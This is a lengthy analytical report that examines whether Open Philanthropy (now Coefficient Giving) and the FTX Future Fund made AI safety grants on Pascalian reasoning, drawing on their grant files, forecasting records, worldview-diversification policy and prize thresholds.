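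One way to reconcile the two is to treat expertise as a substitute for published evidence. The 2011 formula depends on the size of the error, and a specialist who knows everyone in a field might make much smaller errors than an outsider with a spreadsheet. Open Philanthropy accordingly hired specialists and deferred to them. At the GiveWell event, Karnofsky described a "50/40/10 rule". For half of the money in a specialist's portfolio, he and Cari Tuna had to be persuaded that the grants were a good idea. For another 40%, they only had to see how someone who knew more might think so. They approved the last 10% with little scrutiny unless they saw a major red flag.

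Outsiders can't easily check whether the specialists' knowledge reduces the error. Open Philanthropy conceded that its staff were often friends with the people they funded or took advice from, and that this could create an intellectual bubble. If the specialists and their advisers share a mistaken view of AI, consulting more of them won't correct it.

The policy also recommended a shortcut for comparing projects. Instead of assigning a probability to every outcome, which would be ideal, staff could consider how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its goals and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. Karnofsky added that it is often worth aiming for a goal that seems nearly impossible, because such goals can turn out to be more achievable than they look. This is probably the part of the policy most open to the Pascalian charge. In the best case, almost any AI safety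 project helps to save humanity, so staff can't tell a strong project from a hopeless one unless they also compare the odds.

The current version, which Coefficient Giving adapted from the 2016 article, is more guarded. It keeps the comparison between 500 deaths prevented for certain and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, as well as the best and worst cases. But it refers to "a high risk of failure" without the 90% figure and omits the passage about nearly impossible goals. It adds that the funder suspects its models and intuitions err towards optimism, and it includes a rule against funding projects if staff are unsure what success would look like. Its three examples of successful bets are a protein-design laboratory whose leader won a Nobel Prize, the campaign for more housing in American cities, and campaigns that got over 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. None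 concerns existential risk, where nobody can point to a success in the same way.

### The bar of 2,000

Coefficient Giving calculates an explicit expected value for some of its work. Its page *Cost-Effectiveness* explains that the funder measures value in "Coefficient Giving dollars", each worth as much as one extra dollar to somebody earning $50,000 a year. A year of healthy life counts as about 100,000 of these. The bar for funding is currently a return of around 2,000 times the money spent, or roughly one healthy year for every $50. A near-certain 3,000-fold return would clear it, and so would a 10% chance of a 30,000-fold return, which has the same expected value. *Cost-Effectiveness* mostly concerns global health and wellbeing, where the funder's methods are most developed, but it says that similar principles guide the funder's other work.

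The page works through a simplified example, a grant of $350,000 to a team developing a cheap, portable scanner that detects lead in paint. Three things have to happen for the scanner to make much difference:

1. Regulatory bodies validate its accuracy.
2. National regulators use it in countries where lead paint is a serious health risk.
3. Those regulators manage to reduce the lead in paint on the market.

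Staff estimate the probability of each step under several scenarios and multiply their best guesses. They conclude that the project would reduce the global burden of lead by 0.16% in expectation, which is worth about 2.3 billion Coefficient Giving dollars, or 23,000 years of healthy life. Dividing that value by the cost gives a return of around 6,500, so the grant would still clear the bar if the estimate were three times too high.

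The 0.16% is an average over possible outcomes, and very different gambles can produce it. A 16% chance of removing 1% of the burden has the same average as a 0.16% chance of removing all of it, so a risk-neutral funder would treat the two alike.

The same arithmetic applies to probabilities below 10%. The table shows how large the payoff must be for a $1 million grant to meet the bar at those probabilities.

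| Chance of success | Return needed if it succeeds | Healthy years needed if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 2,000-fold | 20,000 |
| 10% | 20,000-fold | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 million-fold | 20 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 billion-fold | 20 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2 trillion-fold | 20 trillion |

If the average person alive today has about 40 healthy years left, 20,000 healthy years are worth the same as 500 lives, which was also the bar for the hypothetical AI safety grant earlier. The break-even chance of preventing extinction is therefore again one in 16 million, counting only people alive today.

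The funder's own examples of hits support the same conclusion. If a success on the scale of the Green Revolution saves a billion people, a one in 2 million chance of achieving it is worth 500 lives in expectation, the same as the certain grant in the policy. Nobody at the funder has said it would make such a grant, and the probabilities used as illustrations are all around 10%. But neither version of the hits-based policy states a minimum probability.

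That omission is defensible, given the problems with thresholds discussed in the previous section. Under the policy, staff can still turn down an extreme long shot if they think the estimate is optimistic, the project has no clear goal or the worst case is too bad. But these are matters of judgement, and two grantmakers could both follow the policy and disagree about whether to fund a project with a one in a million chance of success.

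### The grant to OpenAI

The public files on individual grants might show how staff exercised that judgement, but they leave a lot out. At the time of the 2016 policy, specialists made their case in an internal write-up, and other staff produced a public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Open Philanthropy didn't want staff to avoid good grants merely because they would be hard to explain, and it warned that the public versions would often leave readers unsure whether a decision was right. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, so staff may have estimated the odds for a grant even if its public file gives none.

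In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that most of the expected benefit came from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also expected the money to do some good, but the case for the grant depended on the influence this partnership would give it. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal.

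To explain the size of the grant, staff wrote that they were generally willing to invest a lot for a "relatively small chance of very large impact". This is the closest the file comes to describing a Pascalian gamble, but they didn't say how small the chance was. They described some other probabilities, also without numbers. Staff thought the cause would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI was then "fairly likely" to be extraordinarily important. For the grant to have the intended impact, a board seat would also have to change what OpenAI did in a way that reduced the risk.

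None of the early steps in the chain seems to have had a tiny probability. Karnofsky told the GiveWell audience later that year that nobody knew when very powerful AI might arrive, if ever, but that there was "a decent chance" of it within their lifetimes. If any step had a one in a million chance, it was probably the last, in which a change at one laboratory averts a catastrophe. OpenAI did become one of the leading AI companies, so the judgement about its importance holds up well, but that doesn't show that the board seat made anyone safer.

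The file contains no estimate of the lives at stake and doesn't mention future generations. They may still have played a part, because staff took it as given that AI was a priority and argued only about how to make progress on it. At the same GiveWell event, Karnofsky said that global catastrophes were a priority because they could affect very large numbers of future generations, and that even a small role in preventing one would be a good use of money. A grant can therefore depend on enormous stakes that the funder considered when choosing the cause, even if the grant file doesn't mention them.

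Open Philanthropy recorded some reservations. Its staff had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, which they thought might be either helpful or dangerous, and they expected further disagreements. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The file contains little discussion of the worst case, in which giving money and credibility to a laboratory at the frontier of AI research increases the danger. The closest it comes is a plan to ask, before any renewal, whether OpenAI seemed to be a positive force for reducing the risks.

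### The grants to MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worried about advanced AI since the early 2000s, received a much smaller grant and a much harsher assessment. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 after reviewing five of its recent research results. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and one staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

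Staff were mostly negative, concluding that MIRI had made limited progress and that its main line of research had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other work they might fund. They compared the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not the work was good.

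One of the reasons for giving money anyway resembles a Pascalian argument. Staff thought that supporting the research could be very valuable if it had more potential than it seemed to, particularly as few other funders were likely to support it. But staff also hoped to increase the number and variety of people working on the problem, wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining it, and thought that MIRI deserved some compensation for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

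Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but decided against it mainly because of these doubts about the research. A funder that let a tiny chance of saving the world settle every decision would have found it harder to say no. But this is only modest evidence against the Pascalian charge, because the money could go to other AI safety projects instead, and even a thoroughly Pascalian funder would turn down a long shot if a better one was available.

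In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Staff were still sceptical, given the balance of their advisers' opinions, but they now thought there was a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". They were also less worried that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement, since they had made several others in the field.

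This fits the 2011 argument quite well. Karnofsky wrote that he put more weight on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, because independent estimates reduce the overall error. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one estimate of 10 with an error of 10 gives an adjusted value of about 0.10. A second independent estimate of the same size and quality raises it to about 0.20. But the new review was a single opinion, and a large increase based on it suggests that staff already thought the potential payoff was high.

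"Nontrivial" also describes the chance that the research would prove extremely valuable, not the chance that the grant would prevent a catastrophe. Research could be extremely valuable by reducing the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the grant had a 5% chance of producing such research (both figures are invented, as the file gives none), its chance of preventing a catastrophe would be one in 200,000. Someone could honestly call the 5% chance nontrivial and the one-in-200,000 chance tiny.

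Later grant write-ups reveal less about the reasoning. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) describes a grant of $2,652,500, an amount set by combining the judgements of a committee's members. When a grant's size is set this way, there may be no single chain of reasoning behind it, and different members could have had quite different probabilities in mind. Staff saw the pros and cons much as before. Open Philanthropy gave another $7,703,750 in 2020, which brought its general support for MIRI over these four grants to about $14.6 million.

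Coefficient Giving was much smaller when these files were written. Karnofsky put its grants for 2017 at between $100 million and $200 million, not counting support for GiveWell's top charities, whereas it directed over $1 billion in 2025. The files are therefore better evidence of how it reasoned when it entered the field than of how it reasons now.

### How accurate the staff's forecasts are

The funder does assign probabilities to less dramatic events. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff made when recommending grants. Typical examples were a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date, and an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew a grant. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 as true or false.

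The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning events happened about as often as staff predicted, except at the extremes. Forecasts of 10% or less averaged 6%, but 12% of them came true. Events that staff considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, although that group had just eight scored forecasts.

Good calibration doesn't require much insight. A forecaster who says 50% every time will be perfectly calibrated if half of the events happen. Prieto therefore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. The staff scored 0.217, somewhat better than chance. Prieto noted that most forecasts took only seconds or minutes to make, that the people who made them usually scored them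 too, and that the scored forecasts were not a random sample.

This is more than many funders could show, and it is relevant to the early steps in an argument like the one for the OpenAI grant. But it provides very little evidence about one in a million chances. Suppose that staff had made 743 forecasts of one in a million and that none had come true. That result would be 99.9% likely if the forecasts were right and about 93% likely if the true chance were one in 10,000, so a hundredfold error would probably go unnoticed. Checking such forecasts directly would take millions of cases.

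Small errors also matter more when the probability is low. A gap of six percentage points, like the one between 6% and 12%, makes little difference to a forecast of 50%. At 6% it doubles a grant's expected value, and at one in a million it would multiply that value by about 60,000. Staff might reach one in a million by multiplying a 50% chance, a 20% chance and a one in 100,000 chance. Their forecasting record would then give some support to the first two numbers but none to the third, where the largest errors are likely to be.

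The subject matter is different as well. Prieto (2022) presented the results of *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* at a workshop on forecasting existential risks, and one sample forecast on his slides was whether a research institute would hire at least two postdocs. About half of the staff's forecasts looked no more than two years ahead, and only 13% looked ahead four years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined other people's past forecasts of events ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score.

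Even a perfect record over many decades would not include the probability that matters most to the critics, which is the chance that a grant makes the difference. Staff can find out whether a grantee hired two postdocs, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. If no AI catastrophe ever happens, there will be no way to check a forecast that a particular grant had a one in a million chance of preventing one.

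## Worldview diversification and how grantmakers describe it

A funder has to decide how much money to set aside for AI safety before it can compare AI grants. That first decision could be Pascalian even if every later one looked sensible, because the number of possible future lives could determine it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy adopted worldview diversification to make this decision, and Karnofsky wrote the article explaining why.

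He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour proven charities for the world's poor, another helping farm animals, and another preventing global catastrophes. People who disagree about worldviews may disagree about facts, morality, or method, such as whether to trust rough calculations at all. The funder's policy was to put significant resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible, but the article didn't say how much each should get.

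### The case for backing one worldview

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against caged-hen eggs spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years (200 × 2 × 0.25), or one for each cent.

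Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's should therefore think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as malaria nets. Someone who values the human's year 100 times as much should still think them 100 times as good. Someone who thinks hens don't suffer in a way that matters should think them worthless. The two causes are about equal only within a narrow range of moral weights, so one is probably far better than the other. Karnofsky thought much the same applied to comparisons with global catastrophic risks.

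Uncertainty about how much hens count doesn't obviously narrow the gap between the causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a year of a hen's life counts for a tenth of a year of a human's, and otherwise it counts for nothing. The expected weight is then 1%, and the campaigns are still 100 times as good as the nets.

Investors diversify because losing everything is especially bad for them, but a foundation that achieves nothing doesn't go bankrupt. Karnofsky wrote that the funder aimed to be risk neutral, so it needed another reason to spread its money.

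### The arithmetic of spreading

His main reason was diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI, tens of millions of dollars a year would fund the best opportunities, and ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if it goes to the best one and 1 unit if it goes to any other. Giving the whole budget to the best worldview would then do about 10 units of good, while splitting it evenly would do 14.

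Spreading the money equally: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 units

Putting it all on the best: 2 × 5 = 10 units

If the best worldview is *k* times as good as each of the others, spreading yields *k* + 9 units and concentrating yields 2*k*, so concentrating yields more when *k* is greater than 9.

A funder could also split its money unequally. The last column of this table shows the split that does the most good, assuming that ten times the money always does twice the good.

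| How many times as good the best worldview is | Spread equally | All on the best | Best worldview's share in the ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 53% |
| 9 | 18 | 18 | 72% |
| 100 | 109 | 200 | 99% |
| 1 million | 1,000,009 | 2,000,000 | over 99.9999% |

This argument for spreading funding therefore fails when the stakes are astronomical. If one of ten worldviews is a million times as good as the rest, the ideal split of a $1 billion budget gives the other nine about $23 in total. Karnofsky accepted this point, writing that the argument holds only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value and that a difference of orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns.

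He also worked out what happens if the estimates contain large mistakes. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which ones. Spreading is then sure to yield at least 1,008 units, nearly five times the average of 208 from concentrating on the apparent best. That average is so much lower because there is only a 10% chance of having picked the worldview worth 1,000.

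But this works only because any of the worldviews could turn out to have the enormous payoff. With longtermism, we know in advance which worldview could have it. If one known worldview has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 units and is otherwise worthless, concentrating on it yields 200 units on average, while spreading across worldviews yields 109.

### Cluster thinking

To justify spreading money across worldviews on expected-value grounds, then, the funder has to judge that none is vastly better than the others in expectation. Karnofsky made that judgement, writing that he tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value".

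He contrasted his view with that of people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because so much would be at stake if the arguments were right. He thought such people effectively leave themselves no realistic chance of changing their minds. By the arithmetic above, their focus on the far future is correct as long as the far future, if it matters as they think, offers over 900 times as much good as each alternative.

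A 1% chance isn't tiny, so the position Karnofsky rejected isn't necessarily Pascalian. A funder that won't let a 1% chance of enormous value determine all its grants seems very unlikely to accept the deal in Pascal's mugging, where the odds are one in 10 quadrillion.

Karnofsky found his own kind of uncertainty hard to model formally, but said it was probably something like "cluster thinking", a term from his 2014 post. Berger, who then ran the funder's work on global health and wellbeing, explained the idea in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Someone using cluster thinking consults many heuristics, outside views and judgements and limits how much any one of them can count, rather than multiplying through a single chain of assumptions, as in sequence thinking. Someone trying to maximise expected value could use either method to estimate it.

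In an invented example, one calculation rates AI safety as a million times more valuable than malaria nets. Four other considerations, such as the poor record of similar predictions and the difficulty of noticing mistakes, modestly favour the nets. A funder that multiplies the calculation's result by a 1% chance of its being right will prefer AI safety by about 10,000 to 1. If the calculation and the other considerations each get one vote, the nets win four to one, even if the claim is raised from a million to a billion.

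Cluster thinking therefore protects a funder from the mugger roughly as Karnofsky's 2011 formula did, because the size of a claim can't make up for weak support. But it has no rule for setting the weights. Two people could use it honestly and reach opposite conclusions about AI, and an outsider couldn't easily tell how much the stakes had influenced either of them. Berger said he couldn't always give a tight philosophical defence of a heuristic he was committed to.

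### Agreements made in ignorance

In another of Karnofsky's arguments, people with different and incomparable values negotiate behind a "veil of ignorance", before they know how much money each will have. This argument doesn't require the worldviews to have similar expected value.

Suppose ten people each care about a different cause, and one of them, chosen at random, will receive the whole budget. If the winner spends it all on their own cause, that cause gets 2 units of good and the others get nothing, so before the draw each person can expect 0.2 units for their cause. If they agree to share the budget, every cause gets 1 unit. The eventual winner's cause gets half of what it could have had, but before the draw the agreement is five times as good in expectation for everyone.

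Each person here measures good only by their own standard, so one person's belief that trillions of lives are at stake makes no difference. A longtermist has the same reason to sign the agreement as everybody else. The argument's weak point is that it compares worldviews to people. If worldviews are rival guesses about a single question, and one guess is right, nobody needs to be fair to the wrong ones.

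Karnofsky also gave practical reasons for diversifying. Staff who already know several fields can move money quickly if the funder changes its mind, and they can help donors with different views. Working on several causes also makes the funder's record easier to judge. He thought the funder's work on AI was more likely than not to have no impact at all, so a foundation that worked only on AI might never have a success to learn from. If ten causes each had an independent 20% chance of a big success, there would be an 89% chance of at least one.

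These benefits justify some work in several fields, but not any particular split among them. Karnofsky didn't recommend the policy to individuals giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Worldviews that bargain

In 2018 Karnofsky went further and proposed dividing Open Philanthropy's money into buckets, each with its own standard for grants. The main worldviews were long-termism, near-termism concerned only with humans, and near-termism that included animals. He expected a common standard to put nearly all the money behind one worldview, and he gave several reasons to resist that.

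The result of an expected-value comparison can depend on the choice of unit. Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that a hen's life is worth 1% of a human's and that it is worth nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth 0.5% on average, which is enough for cheap hen campaigns to rank above most ways of helping people. Measured in hen lives, a human is worth 100 on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and helping people ranks far higher. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing between them.

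Another reason bears directly on Pascalian reasoning. Some people reject longtermism because they distrust radical conclusions drawn from speculation about the distant future. Karnofsky called it question-begging to answer them with an expected-value calculation that depends mostly on a speculative number of future people, since doing so takes for granted the method they distrust.

He also found it intuitive that a funder should sometimes fund an outstanding opportunity even if another worldview's ordinary grants score higher. In his example, $1 million spent on a rare disease would improve 2 million years of human life, which is about 1,000 times as good as the usual options for helping people but less than half as good as hen campaigns on the common measure. He would still have funded it, and he thought the principle mattered even more for longtermism, since the potential value of the far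 future could outweigh even extraordinary chances to help people now.

To divide the money, Karnofsky suggested imagining the worldviews as agents with different goals who can make deals. The long-termist agent might get extra money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing in the next 100 years is above some level, and give money up if it is below another. He also proposed enforcing "fairness agreements", deals that the agents would have made before they knew how large the risks were. Under a deal like this, the long-termist budget depends on how likely a catastrophe is as well as how much is at stake.

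Bargaining can go wrong if the long-termist agent cares without limit about unlikely but enormous stakes. Cotra (2021), then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, discussed this problem in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session. Suppose the agents bargain before anyone knows how big the universe is, and each possible size is ten times as large as the one before and half as likely. The long-termist agent gains fivefold in expectation by trading money in one possible universe for the same amount in the next size up. The near-termist agent accepts because it gets money in the likelier universe. The long-termist agent never has a reason to stop trading, so it ends up with no money in a universe of any particular size. Cotra agreed with a reader that this argument requires the expected size of the universe to be infinite.

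In one of Karnofsky's examples, a funder has 80% confidence in one worldview and 20% in another whose best grants, if it is right, are 1,000 times as good. Multiplying confidence by value favours the second worldview by 250 to 1, while splitting the money in proportion to confidence gives it 20%. Karnofsky expected to compromise between these approaches, giving more money to worldviews with more at stake without giving them nearly all of it.

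His own probabilities were substantial. He thought there was "easily over 10%" chance that if civilisation survived the next few hundred years, it could lead to an extremely large and overwhelmingly positive future. He gave a similar chance that he would come to believe that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than the present lives it saves. He remained sceptical of the moral view behind that figure, but still expected to recommend at least half of all available money for long-termist work. His reasons included the enormous stakes, the strength of the opportunities and their neglect by other donors.

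### The current policy

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals as well as people. It still includes the argument from diminishing returns, but only as a secondary one, and acknowledges that it is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger.

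The main argument is now that worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning there is no obvious scale on which to compare them. Coefficient Giving generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard, and acknowledges that its philosophical position is controversial.

Incommensurability protects the policy better than the 2016 judgement did. If longtermist grants turned out to have a million times the expected value of malaria nets, a funder that relied on the expected values being similar would have to move its money, but a funder that rejects the common scale could deny that the comparison means anything. Incommensurability doesn't explain, though, why the catastrophe worldview should get half the money rather than a tenth. That depends on how credible the funder finds the worldview, and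 Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula.

The description of the catastrophic risk worldview refers to "low-probability but high-impact events". The low probability is the chance of the catastrophe, not the chance of a grant making the difference, and "low" could easily mean 5%, so a critic who takes the phrase as an admission of Pascalian reasoning may be misreading it. The phrase fits poorly with the claim that an AI catastrophe is quite likely, but it also has to cover pandemics and other dangers, so it is weak evidence about AI grants.

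### Unstable exchange rates

Separate budgets have a drawback even for people who aren't concerned about Pascal's mugging. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, showed that giving each cause a fixed amount every year can lead a funder to contradict itself about the causes' relative value.

Suppose a funder has fixed budgets for health and AI safety (the numbers here are invented). In the first year, moving $1 million from health to AI safety would save 200 fewer lives but gain 3 units of risk reduction. In the second year, when health projects are better and AI projects worse, moving $1 million from AI safety to health would give up 2 units but save 300 more lives. By leaving the budgets alone, the funder treats a unit of risk reduction as worth at most 67 lives in the first year and at least 150 in the second. Making both transfers would save 100 more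 lives and gain 1 more unit of risk reduction, which is a Pareto improvement (a change that makes something better and nothing worse).

Sempere considered two remedies. The worldviews could trade money with each other, but the terms would then depend on arbitrary factors such as negotiating skill. He preferred to estimate the relative value of each cause, then move money between them until an extra dollar would do equal good in each. Sempere, whose employer researches estimates of this kind, thought the work would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions. He acknowledged that estimates for speculative longtermist work are very rudimentary, and that he knew little about how Open Philanthropy worked internally.

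Some readers replied that he had assumed away most of the problem, because a single person may hold several value systems and there may be no best way to combine them into one consistent set of exchange rates. Another reply was that trades would seldom be possible, because each worldview will always see more value in its own preferred cause. That reply seems weaker, because in the example both sides gain by their own standards without needing to care about the other's cause, as long as their opportunities vary from year to year.

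The choice of remedy matters for the Pascalian charge. Trading removes the waste and leaves each worldview with roughly its original influence, whereas a single exchange rate makes the whole budget depend on the number chosen. Sempere noted that even one basis point of existential risk contains so many years of healthy life that the ratio between the two is practically infinite. He added that funders buy speculative work, which might not reduce the risk or might increase it, so the ratio between actual grants might be much less extreme.

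### How much the policy limits

Diversification stops a worldview from getting the whole budget merely because its stakes are enormous, but staff can still favor grants for the same reason when they spend that worldview's share. A funder that gives longtermism its own bucket no longer multiplies each grant's estimated value by *w*, the probability that the worldview is right, because the bucket's standard already assumes that it is.

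The less effective of the two hypothetical AI grants, which failed both tests, was worth about 50,000 lives when *w* was 50%. Inside a longtermist bucket, *w* is effectively 100%, so the same grant is worth about 100,000 lives. Diversification can therefore make a grant like this look better than a single calculation would.

The grant still might not get the money, because it has to compete with others in the same bucket, and they all have the same future at stake. The invented grant with a one in a million chance is 100 times better, whether the future holds 100 trillion people or a thousand times as many. The stakes help determine the size of the bucket, but the choice between two grants that reduce the same risk depends on which reduces it more per dollar.

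Pascalian reasoning becomes a danger when a longtermist bucket runs out of good grants. A funder with money left in the bucket can save it, give it up or fund weaker and weaker projects, any of which might seem worthwhile when trillions of lives are at stake. In 2016 Open Philanthropy roughly compared grants in every cause, where it could, with giving cash to poor people. That comparison could have served as a check, but under the 2018 plan each bucket would have its own benchmark. Karnofsky expected at least half the money to go to longtermist work, so the policy sets a high limit on how much could be spent for Pascalian reasons.

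### What staff have said

Cotra gives the clearest statement that staff also resist Pascalian reasoning inside a bucket. When asked how far Open Philanthropy diversified within its main areas, she said there were no firm divisions, but that grants could differ in ways that are hard to quantify, including how strong the feedback is, how easily people might delude themselves, and how far an opportunity "feels like a 'Pascal's mugging'". She said these considerations could affect how much money an opportunity received.

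Her remark is more credible because the question hadn't mentioned Pascal's mugging, so she wasn't answering an accusation. But her answer was very short, and she didn't give an example of a grant that lost money for this reason or say at what probability the feeling sets in. She also said in the same session that she mainly did research rather than grantmaking. Her answer is good evidence that staff recognised the problem, but not that it changed many decisions.

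Cotra brought up the comparison again when explaining why she had tried to estimate what the last longtermist dollar could achieve, a project that produced a figure of $200 trillion per world saved. Her team was fairly confident that the near-termist side could spend all of the funder's money on things that seemed "quite good, and not like a Pascal's mugging", but it was less sure about the longtermist side and wanted to find out. This suggests that staff saw Pascalian grants mainly as a risk they might face if they had far more money to spend.

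In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Cotra said the culture among longtermist staff was to try to be the best utilitarian philosophers they could be, while near-termist staff tried to be the best utilitarian economists. She compared the philosophers' arguments to a train to "crazy town". The near-termists get off before the stop where the number of possible future lives makes existential risk the only thing that matters. The longtermists stay on, and she allowed that there might be further stops.

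Cotra said that the near-termist side used quantitative estimates "way, way more" than the longtermist side. Near-termist staff could choose from hundreds of causes and calculate how many lives each would improve per dollar. Longtermist staff worked on problems that perhaps ten people in the world were studying, and spent most of their effort finding anyone who wanted to work on them.

This makes it less likely that staff approved grants by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff. But it also means they often had no estimate that would have shown them when a grant's chance of making the difference was tiny. A grantmaker looking for capable people in a neglected field could fund much the same grants whether that chance was one in 10,000 or one in 100 million.

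Berger described the disagreement between the two sides as one of degree. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said people on his side were happy to bet on expected value but wanted to pull back a little sooner than a typical longtermist. He was sympathetic to the idea that most ethical value lies in the far future, but he doubted that people could predict or influence it well enough for the idea to guide their actions, and was reluctant to go "100% all in".

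He also said that the longtermist team was spending significantly less than its budget because it didn't know where to put the money. This may be the staff's most telling statement, because it describes what they did with money they already had. If any minute chance of saving trillions of lives had been good enough, they could easily have found something to fund. But a patient Pascalian might also save the money and wait for better odds. Cotra gave a similar reason for not spending more at the time. She expected more and better opportunities in the medium term.

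Berger led the other half of the organisation and had no obvious reason to flatter the longtermists, though he was describing colleagues' work rather than his own. The interviewer was friendly, since Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky was more closely involved in dividing the money, and in his 2018 account he was unusually frank about how much the stakes influenced him despite his moral doubts. He worried, among other things, that if the funder committed entirely to longtermism, most of its impact might be unobservable or occur only in "extremely low-probability cases". He presented this as a problem for learning and building a track record, not as a reason to think such grants were a mistake.

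He also wrote that staff would only advise on how to divide money between the buckets, and that the donors behind Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz, would make the final decision. His account and his colleagues' interviews therefore can't show what persuaded the two donors.

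## The Future Fund's prizes and the published probabilities of AI catastrophe

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund tried to spell out in advance what would change its mind about AI, which funders' policies and interviews rarely reveal. Its AI Worldview Prize offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved the fund's probabilities of AGI and of an AI catastrophe. Beckstead wrote that the fund's interest in AI depended on some very difficult judgement calls, which he thought others had not scrutinised enough. He considered it "really possible" that all the work on AI was "a misguided sideshow". If it was, he wanted to know quickly, because the answer would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

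### What the fund offered to pay for

The announcement listed three probabilities, with thresholds at which the fund's thinking about AI would change significantly.

| Question | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through loss of control of AGI, if someone develops AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
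| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |

The Future Fund offered $500,000 for any published analysis that moved one of these numbers to a threshold, and $1.5 million for moving the catastrophe figure or the 2043 figure below 3% or above 75%. It also offered smaller prizes of $15,000 to $200,000 for useful work that moved the numbers less or not at all.

The 15% assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. A straight line between Beckstead's figures for 2043 and 2100 gives about a 39% chance of that, which makes the overall probability of catastrophe about 5.8% (39% × 15%). Rose Hadshar, who later worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to compare published estimates of AI risk, also lists the fund's overall probability as 5.8%. At the lower thresholds, the overall probability would have been 1.4%.

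The fund was judging a contest about its own beliefs, which gave it a reason to find critics unconvincing. Beckstead conceded that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. The forecasting company Good Judgment was therefore to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to review some of the best-received entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had refused it, the fund would pay at least $200,000. The panel could not make the fund change its probabilities or its grants.

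The fund never paid any of the prizes. Its team resigned seven weeks after the contest launched and six weeks before its deadline, and FTX went bankrupt. Beckstead, by then writing in a personal capacity, said payment seemed very unlikely and encouraged entrants to save their work for a contest Open Philanthropy was planning.

### What the thresholds reveal

A funder that decided based on the stakes alone should hardly care whether the probability of catastrophe is 15% or 3%. The hypothetical $1 million research grant from the start of this report saves about 5 million lives in expectation if we count future people. If the risk is a fifth as large, the grant still saves about a million, which is 2,000 times the bar. But the Future Fund was willing to pay $1.5 million to learn that the risk was below 3%, and $500,000 to learn that it was about half what Beckstead thought. This is decent evidence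 that the probability of catastrophe influenced its decisions.

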